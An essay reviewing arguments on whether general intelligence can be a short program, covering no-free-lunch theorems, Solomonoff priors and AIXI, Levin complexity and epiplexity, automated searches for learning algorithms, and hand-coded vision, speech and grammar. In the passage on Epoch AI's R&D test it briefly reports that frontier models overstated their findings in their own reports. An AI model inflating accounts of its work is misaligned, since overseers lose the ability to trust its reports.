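| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both rules make 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. Each makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three histories, two on another three, and three on the last. The other 126 rules have the same record. Putnam's recipe, applied to the first rule, produces NTN, the sequence on which that rule is always wrong.

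Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a researcher picks the algorithm that did best on data held back from training. By Wolpert's reasoning, this is no better justified than picking the one that did worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to that of another who learns from data in a different way.

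But the theorem doesn't favour domain knowledge either. A program built from expert knowledge of oatmeal is still one of the 128 rules, so it also makes 12 mistakes in 24. Expertise helps only if some histories are more likely than others, and then a general learner may be able to use that fact too.

### A simplicity prior as a reply

Lattimore and Hutter object to treating every labelling as equally likely. Even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, this assumption makes it as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. They prefer Solomonoff's prior, which gives more probability to labellings that a short program can produce, and they prove that some algorithm does better than chance under this prior.

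The proof needs only one case where the algorithm beats chance. Suppose the algorithm has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of items, and every label was 1. It guesses 1 for the rest. "Always 1" is a very short program, so its prior probability stays above a fixed level however many items there are. As the number of items grows, the probability of each labelling that changes to 0 just at the end shrinks towards zero. The algorithm therefore does slightly better than chance in this case, and it can ensure that it does no worse than chance in all others.

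Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak", since the algorithm has learned only to expect an unbroken run to continue. They also describe a stronger algorithm that does well on every compressible problem, but a computer can only approach its answers in the limit. That algorithm still needs good training data, and they doubt that any algorithm would do well without it. Their reply shows that the no-free-lunch theorem depends on its assumption that all problems are equally likely, but it doesn't supply a general learner that anyone can run.

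### Who has to justify the assumption?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics of Wolpert concede too much when they propose another distribution over learning situations, because they then have to defend it. Wolpert himself assumed that all learning situations are equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. His defence was that all algorithms again perform equally well if we average over all possible distributions. But this treats all the distributions as equally likely, which repeats his original assumption at the level of distributions.

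Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no such assumption. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. For sequences this follows from Putnam's recipe, since a program that prints ω_P predicts it perfectly. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, but some can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no algorithm is best.

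Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard methods have two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With enough data, it is mathematically guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best candidate in the set, in any domain. The method is general and its code is short, but someone has to supply the model. For a fair comparison with hand-coding, we should count the model as well as the code, since the model may contain a little domain knowledge or a great deal.

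### Do neural networks prefer simple data?

Whether one model can serve many domains depends on how much the domains have in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are nearly always compressible and that neural networks already prefer compressible data. They first prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then almost certainly no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset, because such a classifier would give a short description of the labels, and random labels have none.

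The same reasoning gives a test for real datasets. A trained network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, though the compressed file must also include the network. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of their tabular datasets, and of two standard image datasets, to far below their uncompressed size. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

Goldblum and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on tables by turning each column into a pixel. Convolutional networks are designed for images. They detect small local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture, which makes no sense for a table of airline delays. The networks still predicted well. Their error on new data was close to a mathematical upper limit, which is the training error plus a margin that grows with the compressed size of the network and shrinks with the number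 of examples. So a preference for simple solutions explained most of their success, even though the knowledge built into them was about images.

Two further experiments used language models. In the first, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured each sequence's complexity by the shortest expression that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose, and its largest version favoured simple sequences more than its smallest did.

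GPT-3 might have learned its preference for simple sequences from human text, so the second experiment used untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights. These also produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, with complexity measured by the length of the repeating block. Some of the preference is therefore present before training, though training on text strengthened it.

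Goldblum and colleagues also calculated that choosing a specialised learner is easy to automate. A program could pick the best of 100 million candidate learners by their scores on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen learner's true error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. So a general system could consist of many specialised learners and a short program that chooses among them. But people would still have to write the candidates, or a program that generates them, and running them all would take a lot of computing.

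These experiments are good evidence against using the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that each domain needs its own method. They are weaker evidence that any network comes close to Solomonoff's ideal. The sequences were very short, and the complexity measures covered only arithmetic and repetition. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well.

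Sterkenburg is sceptical about similar findings by other researchers, who compared random networks with a common file-compression method. Any predictor corresponds to a way of assigning code lengths, with shorter codes for data it gives higher probability, so every predictor favours data that are simple by its own measure. The claim that networks favour simple data is therefore informative only if we specify the language used to measure simplicity.

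### Hiding knowledge in the universal computer

Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to whatever is short to write on the chosen universal computer. Lattimore and Hutter call the prior universal because it doesn't favour one class of structured problems over another, but if the computer has a built-in command for vision, the prior contains knowledge of vision too.

The invariance theorem is the usual answer, and Sterkenburg explains how much it proves. If two people choose their computers first and then measure longer and longer data, their measured complexities per bit will converge. If one of them chooses a computer after seeing the data, the two measurements can differ by any amount. So the theorem gives some protection against hidden knowledge as long as nobody chooses the language to suit the problem. C meets this condition for vision and humour, since its designers wanted a language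 for operating systems, but three hundred lines that call a ready-made vision library would not.

Eventual convergence is also less useful for learners that people can run, because two computable approximations of Solomonoff induction need not end up agreeing. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that this creates a dilemma for the method's defenders. They cannot both rely on approximations to make it practical and claim that different choices of computer lead to the same predictions in the end.

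The problem is worse for agents. A bad choice of computer causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it finds out the right answer whatever it guessed. But an agent finds out only about the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter used this to construct two universal priors that make AIXI perform very badly.

In the first, the agent's goal covers only a fixed number of steps, *m*. The modified computer treats the first *m* bits of every program as a mask, and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1 before passing it to the world. Every mask is equally likely, so when AIXI averages over them all, it rates every sequence of actions as equally good. Leike and Hutter admit that this computer is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. The result also fails if the agent runs for more than *m* steps.

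Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is a prior that gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from it. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never gets evidence that deviating is safe.

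Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior gives 99% of the weight to the threatening world, where disobeying the policy brings zero reward. The policy is to press the left button forever, which gives an average reward of 0.02, while the right button would give 1. Under this prior, disobeying has at most a 1% chance of being safe, so the agent values the right button at no more than 0.01 and keeps pressing the left one. This policy takes only a few lines to describe, so requiring a small universal computer would not clearly exclude the prior.

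These constructions also affect what "best" means in the LessWrong claim. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the scorer and the agent use the same universal computer. Leike and Hutter show that if the two use different ones, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

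Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration alleviates the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a possible world at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example, it would ignore the threat about one time in a hundred. A single reward from the right button would then refute the threat for good, but if the threat were real, the experiment would be a disaster. Exploration adds only a little code, so the agent stays almost as simple.

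### Is complexity an artefact of interpretation?

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) raises the more radical objection that there is no objective complexity for a universal computer to measure. In Bennett's formal system, a fact is the set of world states in which it holds. An interpreter, such as a computer or a brain, has a vocabulary of facts that it can each express in one word, and the complexity of a statement is the number of words the interpreter needs to express it.

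Suppose the world has four possible states. The word *a* means that it is in state 1, 2 or 4, and *b* means state 1, 3 or 4. To say that the world is in state 1 or 4, the interpreter needs both words. If we add a word *c* for "state 1 or 4", the same statement takes one word. An interpreter with a word for every possible fact could say everything in one word, and no statement would be simpler than any other. The same is true if we measure length in bits. Four states form 16 possible sets, so each word takes four bits unless there is a reason to give some words shorter codes.

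Simplicity seems to go with good generalisation in practice, but Bennett attributes the generalisation to a hypothesis's weakness, which means ruling out no more than it has to. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing the weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. A finite vocabulary can express only some hypotheses briefly, and if those are the weak ones, short hypotheses will generalise well too. Bennett argues that this usually happens because programmers design languages to be versatile and natural selection favours adaptable organisms.

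The interpreter with a word for everything is only a limiting case. Even a world of 300 states would need about 2 × 10^90 words, so every real machine has a limited vocabulary, and on a fixed machine the differences in program length are real. Bennett's claim that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which Bennett defends by arguing that no goal is privileged over another. This assumption resembles the one that Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject in the no-free-lunch theorems, and it needs a justification for the same reason.

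## Running time and search: what a short program can cost

A program that plays perfect chess can be very short. It needs the rules of the game and a procedure called minimax, which works like this:

1. List every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw.
2. Work backwards from the endings. On the player's turns, choose the move with the best result. On the opponent's turns, assume the move that is worst for the player.
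3. Play the move that comes out best.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimate that the rules take a few hundred bytes, or a few thousand bits, and minimax adds little. Three hundred lines of C came to about 72,000 bits. By length, then, a perfect specialist may be simpler than a general learner, contrary to the LessWrong commenter's claim that specialised intelligence is the harder kind.

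The program is useless, though, because it would never make its first move. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that chess games of typical length allow about 10^120 lines of play. A computer that checked 10^18 of them a second would need about 3 × 10^94 years. Storing a result for each position would avoid much repetition, but Tromp estimates that there are about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and checking each one once at the same speed would take more than 10^19 years.

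Chess programs that play well in the time available are usually much longer than one that plays out every continuation. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has a network with tens of millions of weights that let it judge a position directly. Nobody has shown that a much shorter program couldn't play as well in the same time. But we learn little from comparing the lengths of two programs unless we also say how long they may run.

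### Levin complexity

One way to count both is to add them together. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes, then

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p) : U(p)=x\}.$$

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search. Someone who can recognise a good program but doesn't know how to write one can search in rounds. In round *k*, they run every program of ℓ bits, for each ℓ up to *k*, for 2^(*k*−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program of ℓ bits that takes *t* steps finishes in round ℓ + log₂ *t*, and round *k* takes roughly 2^*k* steps. Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would take.

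A 40-bit program that runs for a thousand steps scores about 50, and the search reaches it after about 10^15 steps, which takes well under a second on the computer above. For a 72,000-bit learner, which is a few hundred lines of code, the search would take more than 10^21,000 steps, even if the learner itself were fast. That makes it impossible to find by blind search, as is Tromp's program for the primes.

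Levin complexity is a poor guide to whether a program is practical to run, because it adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Even if a program of a few thousand bits needed 10^60 steps to print the best move for every chess position, the running time would add only 200 bits, so perfect chess would still count as very simple. A reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* made the same objection using 3-SAT. A problem that takes 2^100 years to solve adds about 160 bits for running time, while writing the problem into the program takes several kilobytes. The reader proposed adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

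The same reader described how a program that searches for an AGI could cheat by skipping the search and returning the search program, to be run when the "AGI" starts up. Squark replied that such an AGI would have to finish the search before it did anything else, so it would score badly on any measure of intelligence that takes time into account. That deals with the cheat, but the main objection stands, because although the logarithm suits someone looking for an unknown program, anyone who already has the program still has to wait for all *t* steps.

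Another commenter pointed to encryption. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random. The program is short and fast, so the sequence has low Levin complexity, but a learner without the key would have to break the cipher to predict it. Squark compared this to an exam question that nobody can answer, which doesn't affect how the candidates rank. That holds for rankings, but we still have no measure of how much a real learner could get out of the data.

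### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity has a similar defect. As Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, it counts randomness along with structure, so a string of coin flips gets a very high score although it contains nothing to learn. Kolmogorov proposed counting the structure separately. Finzi and colleagues do this for an observer with limited computing power, and call the result epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

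Their definition starts from a description in two parts, a program that predicts the data and the further bits needed to correct its predictions. Let *X* be the data, let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can calculate probabilities for the data, and generate samples like them, within *T* steps, and let *P*(*X*) be the probability that a program *P* gives to the data. The best program is the one that makes the whole description shortest on average:

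$$P^{\star}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{\ell(P)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity of the data is ℓ(*P*\*), the length of that program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to an observer with *T* steps. Suppose the data are a million bits long. If a 5,000-bit program lets us write them in 900,000 bits, it is worth including because it saves 95,000 bits in total. A 200,000-bit program that did the same would add 100,000 bits. For a million coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is a million bits.

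This definition sensibly treats the cipher's output as random for observers without the key, even though it is simple for anyone who has it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum possible entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the data's length). Its epiplexity is nearly constant.

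With unlimited time, minimax is the best description of perfect chess play, which therefore contains very little information. Under a realistic time limit, minimax is too slow, and an observer has to rely on something more like AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero learned without human games, so its short training program and the rules of chess are enough to reproduce its weights. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity. Their bits came from computation, whereas a language learner has to get most of its bits from text.

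### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Of their two methods, the one that needs less compute uses the network's loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data. The estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the loss falls quickly and then levels off, the network had little to learn. If it never falls, the data look random. A long, large fall means the network has learned a lot of structure.

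The test used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What happened in training | Structure learned | Remaining randomness |
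|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss fell quickly to its minimum | Little | Little |
| 30 | Loss did not fall | Almost none | Close to the maximum |
| 54 | Loss kept falling slowly | Much | Moderate |

Three equally short programs thus produced data that, for the same kind of learner, were trivial in one case, hopeless in another and rich in the third. The length of the program behind a subject is a very poor guide to how much a learner with limited time has to learn about it.

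A second experiment with rule 54 showed a trade-off between program length and running time. One group of networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while another wrote out 16 intermediate stages, each four steps further on. The direct networks did better at small computing budgets, and they learned more structure as their budgets grew. They had probably learned to recognise moving patterns in the rows and what happens when these collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had found the brute-force solution of applying the short rule repeatedly.

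They consider this reversal unusual, and expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets. When they compared equal amounts of English text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. They also give a formula for estimating epiplexity in much larger datasets, based on published measurements of how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. For a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, the estimate approaches about 90 billion bits of structure as computing increases. This is about ninety times Turing's figure for an adult mind, though no person reads that much text.

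These estimates are crude. The loss-curve method usually gives a result several times higher than the more rigorous one, which has a second network learn from the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. Both methods depend on what neural networks happen to learn, so a much shorter program might exist that nobody has thought of. The theory is little help here, because Finzi and colleagues have proved only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, and even that proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also points out that neither method gives a signal for training better learners that takes little compute.

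### The argument that AGI is too hard to find

Squark's post is about the effort of finding a program, and it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the commenter who thought general intelligence was easy. The commenter had in mind an agent with short code but an impossibly long running time. Squark wanted a program that is both general and efficient, and suspected that any such program has high Levin complexity, in which case searching for it would take exponentially long.

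*Computation complexity of AGI design* gives every program an intelligence score that accounts for the resources it uses. Designing an AGI then means finding a program with a high score. Squark conjectured that this gets exponentially harder as the program gets longer, because the task resembles NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all the others. Squark saw AGI as a similar "magic wand", since anyone who had one could use it to solve every other problem.

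Squark drew a more specific analogy from Solomonoff induction. A version limited to programs that run for at most *T* steps takes on the order of *T* × 2^*T* steps. Under certain assumptions about accuracy, anyone who could solve NP-complete problems instantly could manage the calculation. Squark presented these points as suggestive, not as a proof.

Evolution is an obvious problem for this argument, since it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Squark attributed this to luck, arguing that in an infinite universe even extremely improbable events happen somewhere. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they would find that it had evolved in their own past however unlikely that was.

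The timing needed a further explanation. If life has to get through several very improbable steps before its planet becomes uninhabitable, the steps will usually be spread fairly evenly over the available time on the planets where it succeeds. By Squark's figures, the Earth will lose its trees in 0.6 billion years and its oceans in 1.1 billion. But human intelligence seems to have developed in a burst after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which doesn't look like a series of lucky steps hundreds of millions of years apart.

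Squark therefore divided intelligence into two modules. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity and appeared once, by luck. The easy module, E, can be improved by ordinary natural selection. Before H appeared, an early version of E worked with a rough substitute that could handle only a narrow range of cases. Once H replaced the substitute, improvements to E became much more useful, and selection improved it quickly. Squark acknowledged that the account would be less plausible if some other ingredient of intelligence had appeared shortly before H. The best candidate was hands, which Squark thought were just old enough, at about 100 million years, to avoid this problem.

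On this view, nobody will design an AGI from scratch. People would have to reverse-engineer the brain, copy H and write a better E. A large government project could perhaps do that, but a small group could not.

### Worst cases and good approximations

Several readers replied that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. As far as anyone knows, every method will be slow on some large problems, but the problems people actually need to solve may be much easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on a related argument about the limits of superhuman AI, gives examples from the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Trying every route is hopeless for more than a few dozen cities. Yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest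 possible.

The essay also mentions chess and Go, which are computationally hard in the formal sense when the board can be any size. Computers still beat the best human players, because they only had to play better than people, who don't play perfectly. Finding an AGI may be similar, since nobody needs the program with the highest possible score and a hard problem can have many solutions that are good enough.

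Squark accepted part of this but correctly pointed out that there are also theories of average cases and of approximation, and that some problems remain hard under both. For certain NP-complete problems, even getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. But Squark gives no reason to think that designing an AGI is one of these problems. Proving it would require a precise description of the problem and of which solutions count, and the post offers only the analogy.

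One commenter compared the two modules with what computers could do at the time. Programs could play chess and schedule deliveries, which chimpanzees cannot do, but they could not see their way through a jungle or manage the politics of a pack, which wolves can. This suggested that the difficult part of intelligence evolved long before humans. Squark replied that the existence of a hard step was more certain than its timing, and that the brain's methods were too irregular for anyone to reinvent without copying them. Squark also said that proving theorems requires real creativity. AI systems now prove new theorems, and nobody built them by copying a module from the brain. This is strong evidence that reverse engineering is not the only route, at least for that kind of ability.

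### How lucky was evolution?

In a different reply, a commenter pointed to the development of individual brains. Even if evolution arrived at this process by a fluke, the process now works over and over. Each brain grows from a few tens of thousands of genes and the cells around them, none of which is intelligent. The commenter concluded that anyone who understood the process would be well on the way to building an AGI.

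The instructions for the hard module have to fit in a genome, which limits how complicated the module can be. But those instructions could still have been hard to find. Squark could therefore accept the whole reply, because the post already recommended studying the brain.

Evidence from other animals is more of a problem for Squark. Readers mentioned dolphins, octopuses and some birds, which show considerable intelligence but are not close relatives of humans. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had developed this point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which one reader recommended to Squark. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it also evolved in octopuses. If octopuses developed good memory and problem-solving independently, these abilities were probably not a fluke. The evidence doesn't cover abilities that only humans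 have, such as full language, so human intelligence could still have depended on a lucky step late in its evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom also show that the argument from luck depends on how observers should reason about their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. In a large enough universe, every observer will find that intelligence evolved, whether this was easy or nearly impossible, so the fact that it happened here tells us almost nothing. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because it would then appear on more planets.

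Squark preferred a third approach but admitted that the post's own treatment was "unforgivably oversimplified". Without agreement on the rule, we can't use the existence of human intelligence to infer much about how hard it was for evolution to find. The argument from luck removes an objection to Squark's conjecture but adds no evidence for it.

### Does NP-complete mean exponentially hard?

Even a proof that designing an AGI is NP-complete would not show that it takes exponential time. One NP-complete problem is to choose as many points in a network as possible, with no two directly linked. It stays NP-complete for networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. For these networks, Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan's *Applications of a Planar Separator Theorem* (1980) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

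Squark's conjecture of exponential difficulty therefore needs more support than a resemblance to NP-complete problems. But a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential can still be extremely long. For example, 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) grows this slowly, but it is more than 10^1,300 when *n* is 72,000. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question.

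A faster method for 3-SAT would not necessarily make it quick to search for programs either. We could turn the question "is there an *n*-bit program that passes this test?" into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation has to describe every step of running the test. For a 72,000-bit learner that trains for 10^15 steps, the problem would have at least 10^15 variables. Even if the method's running time grew less than exponentially with the number of variables, it could still take longer than trying all 2^72,000 programs.

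Worst-case results don't show how well an informed search would do, so we need to look at searches people have actually run.

### Machines that search for learning algorithms

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve learning algorithms from almost nothing. Each candidate was a short program with three parts that began empty: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search repeatedly picked a few candidates at random, copied the best of them with a small change, such as an added or altered instruction, and discarded the oldest candidate in the population.

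The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, which uses the error at the output to adjust each weight. It then added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. On simple image-sorting tasks, the best evolved program was right 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a small hand-designed network.

Even for easy problems, accurate programs could be as rare as one in 10^12 candidates. The system could test up to 10,000 candidates a second on each processor core, so a single core sampling at random would take about three years to find one. Picking out one candidate in 10^12 takes about 40 bits of information, which is very little for a learning algorithm. The number is this low partly because the instructions already included operations on whole lists and grids of numbers, which neural networks use. Real and colleagues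 also supplied the three-part layout, the tasks and the scoring. They removed most human knowledge about learning from the programs, but some remained in the language the programs were written in.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a search for a learning rule closer to the state of the art. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and researchers normally write the rule that turns its experience into changes to its weights. Here a second neural network, called DiscoRL, served as the rule. Many agents used it to learn to play games, and the system adjusted DiscoRL's own weights so that the agents would earn more reward.

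The rule discovered through play on 57 Atari video games outperformed the existing hand-designed rules on those games, and it also worked well on games that the search had not used. The search took about 600 million steps of play per game, or some 34 billion in all. That is a small effort compared with decades of research, but the search began with the results of that research. People designed both kinds of network, fixed the meaning of some of the agent's predictions, such as the value of each action, and supplied the games and the method of adjusting the rule. The search determined what the agent's other predictions should mean.

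DiscoRL is also not a short program in the sense of the LessWrong claim. Its rule consists of the weights of a network, which count towards the length of the learner. A search that follows gradients (the directions in which small changes to the weights improve the result) works best with many adjustable numbers, so a good long learner may be easier to find than a good short one.

Language models can search in a third way, by reading about earlier methods, proposing new ones and running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The models had to improve on existing training methods, and the standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that they had not seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

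The best attempt by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing. The models' own reports overstated their findings. Unlike the evolving programs in *AutoML-Zero*, these models had learned from much of the published research on machine learning, and people had chosen a problem known to have a solution.

The test covers only one invention, and another might have given a better or worse result. Still, it is a useful check on the claim that a short learner must be quick to write. The models could already write long programs and run experiments without help. They mostly failed to find an idea for how to train, which takes far less space to write down than the software around it.

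## The record of hand-coding perception, language and social reasoning

The LessWrong commenter thought that general intelligence was easy to code and that human skills such as seeing, talking and joking were hard. Researchers have been writing programs for these skills by hand since the 1960s, so we can check the second claim against their results. Most of the programs took years of work and handled only part of the skill, and systems that learn have now replaced nearly all of them. This is evidence that the skills take a lot of work to code by hand, but weaker evidence that they need long programs, because the researchers may have missed shorter ones.

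### Vision

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, asked summer workers at MIT to build a large part of a visual system. The program would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. In July it was to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would move on to batteries, tools, cups and cigarette packets with writing on them.

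Papert divided the work among eleven people. Some wrote functions for colour and texture, while others wrote programs to find regions with a constant surface, trace their outlines and split the outlines into lines and curves. Knowledge about objects went into rules that paired a pattern with an action. The pattern for a cylinder had two faces, one smooth and convex and the other with four edges: a line, a convex curve, a line parallel to the first, and a concave curve.

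This pattern describes a clean cylinder in full view. It no longer matches if a hand covers one of the lines, and a mug needs another pattern for its handle. The work continued well after the summer, and *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still gave a detailed account of the group's vision research.

Later researchers moved away from describing objects one by one and designed measurements useful for any object. The best known is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It takes a small patch around a distinctive point in the image and divides it into a 4 × 4 grid. In each cell it adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers for the patch. These numbers stay roughly the same if someone enlarges the picture, rotates it or changes the lighting. A learning algorithm then used them to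 classify the image, so people were now writing only part of the system by hand.

Designed features lost their lead in 2012, in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had five guesses at the main object in each picture, from a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network that learned its own features from 1.2 million examples. It was wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, while the best rival, which used designed features, was wrong on 26.2%.

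In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that researchers had largely established the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s. He thinks the breakthrough had to wait until people began to use graphics chips for AI. So the method that won was known, and fairly short to write down, for more than twenty years before it could do the job.

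Narayanan also writes that self-driving cars, which have to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles in real time, are already much safer than human drivers. Machine vision deserves slightly less credit than this suggests, because many of these cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps. Still, their task is much harder than recognising balls and bricks on a plain background.

### Speech

In speech recognition, learning systems began to win much earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Many entrants relied on human knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and needed much more computation.

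Rules for speech are difficult to write. An expert might describe the sound *t* as a short silence followed by a burst of noise, but many Americans pronounce the *t* in "water" almost like a *d*, and the one in "last night" often disappears. The rule needs exceptions for neighbouring sounds, accents and speaking speeds, and these exceptions affect one another.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states that the listener cannot observe directly, with a few states for each phoneme. Each state has a probability of producing any particular sound and a probability of leading to each other state. The system estimates all these probabilities from recordings. Given a new recording *A*, it looks for the words *W* that best account for it:

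$$\hat{W}=\arg\max_{W} P(W)\,P(A\mid W).$$

Here *P*(*W*) is how likely people are to say the words, and *P*(*A* | *W*) is how likely those words are to sound like the recording. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" a hundred times as often. The system rates "recognise speech" as 50 times more likely, without needing a hand-written rule to choose between the two phrases.

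People still supplied parts of these systems, usually the list of phonemes and a pronouncing dictionary. According to Sutton, deep learning later reduced the human contribution further, used even more computation and much larger training sets, and gave far better results.

### A hand-written grammar of English

The English Resource Grammar is one of the largest attempts to write down the structure of a language by hand. Dan Flickinger and colleagues at Stanford have developed it since 1994. It analyses how the words in a sentence fit together and produces a logical outline of the sentence's meaning. It is also meant to reject ungrammatical strings of words.

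Copestake and Flickinger reported in *An open source grammar development environment and broad-coverage English grammar using HPSG* that the grammar had taken about eleven person-years by 2000. It had over 15,000 lines of rules and a hand-built lexicon of about 30,000 lines. Several people had contributed, but only four had ever understood the core well enough to do large-scale work on it. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger 2018) and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger 2024) describe its later growth.

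| Year | Words in the lexicon | Syntactic rules | What it could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 5,000 | – | 83% of utterances in dialogues about meetings and travel |
| 2014 | 38,000 | 210 | The right analysis for 88% of newspaper sentences |
| 2018 | 40,000 | 250 | The right analysis for 93% of the same sentences |
| 2024 | 45,000 | 300 | At least one analysis for 95.9% of newspaper sentences |

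The last row uses an easier test than the two above it. The test only requires that an analysis exist, and nobody checked whether it was right. The 2014 version already scored 96% on this test. Part of the improvement between 2014 and 2018 also came from a better tool for checking the results.

The grammar does worst on long sentences. In the 2024 test it analysed all 58 sentences of up to five words, but only 20 of the 26 sentences of 46 to 50 words. After thirty years it still lacked some ordinary constructions, including "Nobody move" and "The harder the task, the more she relished it".

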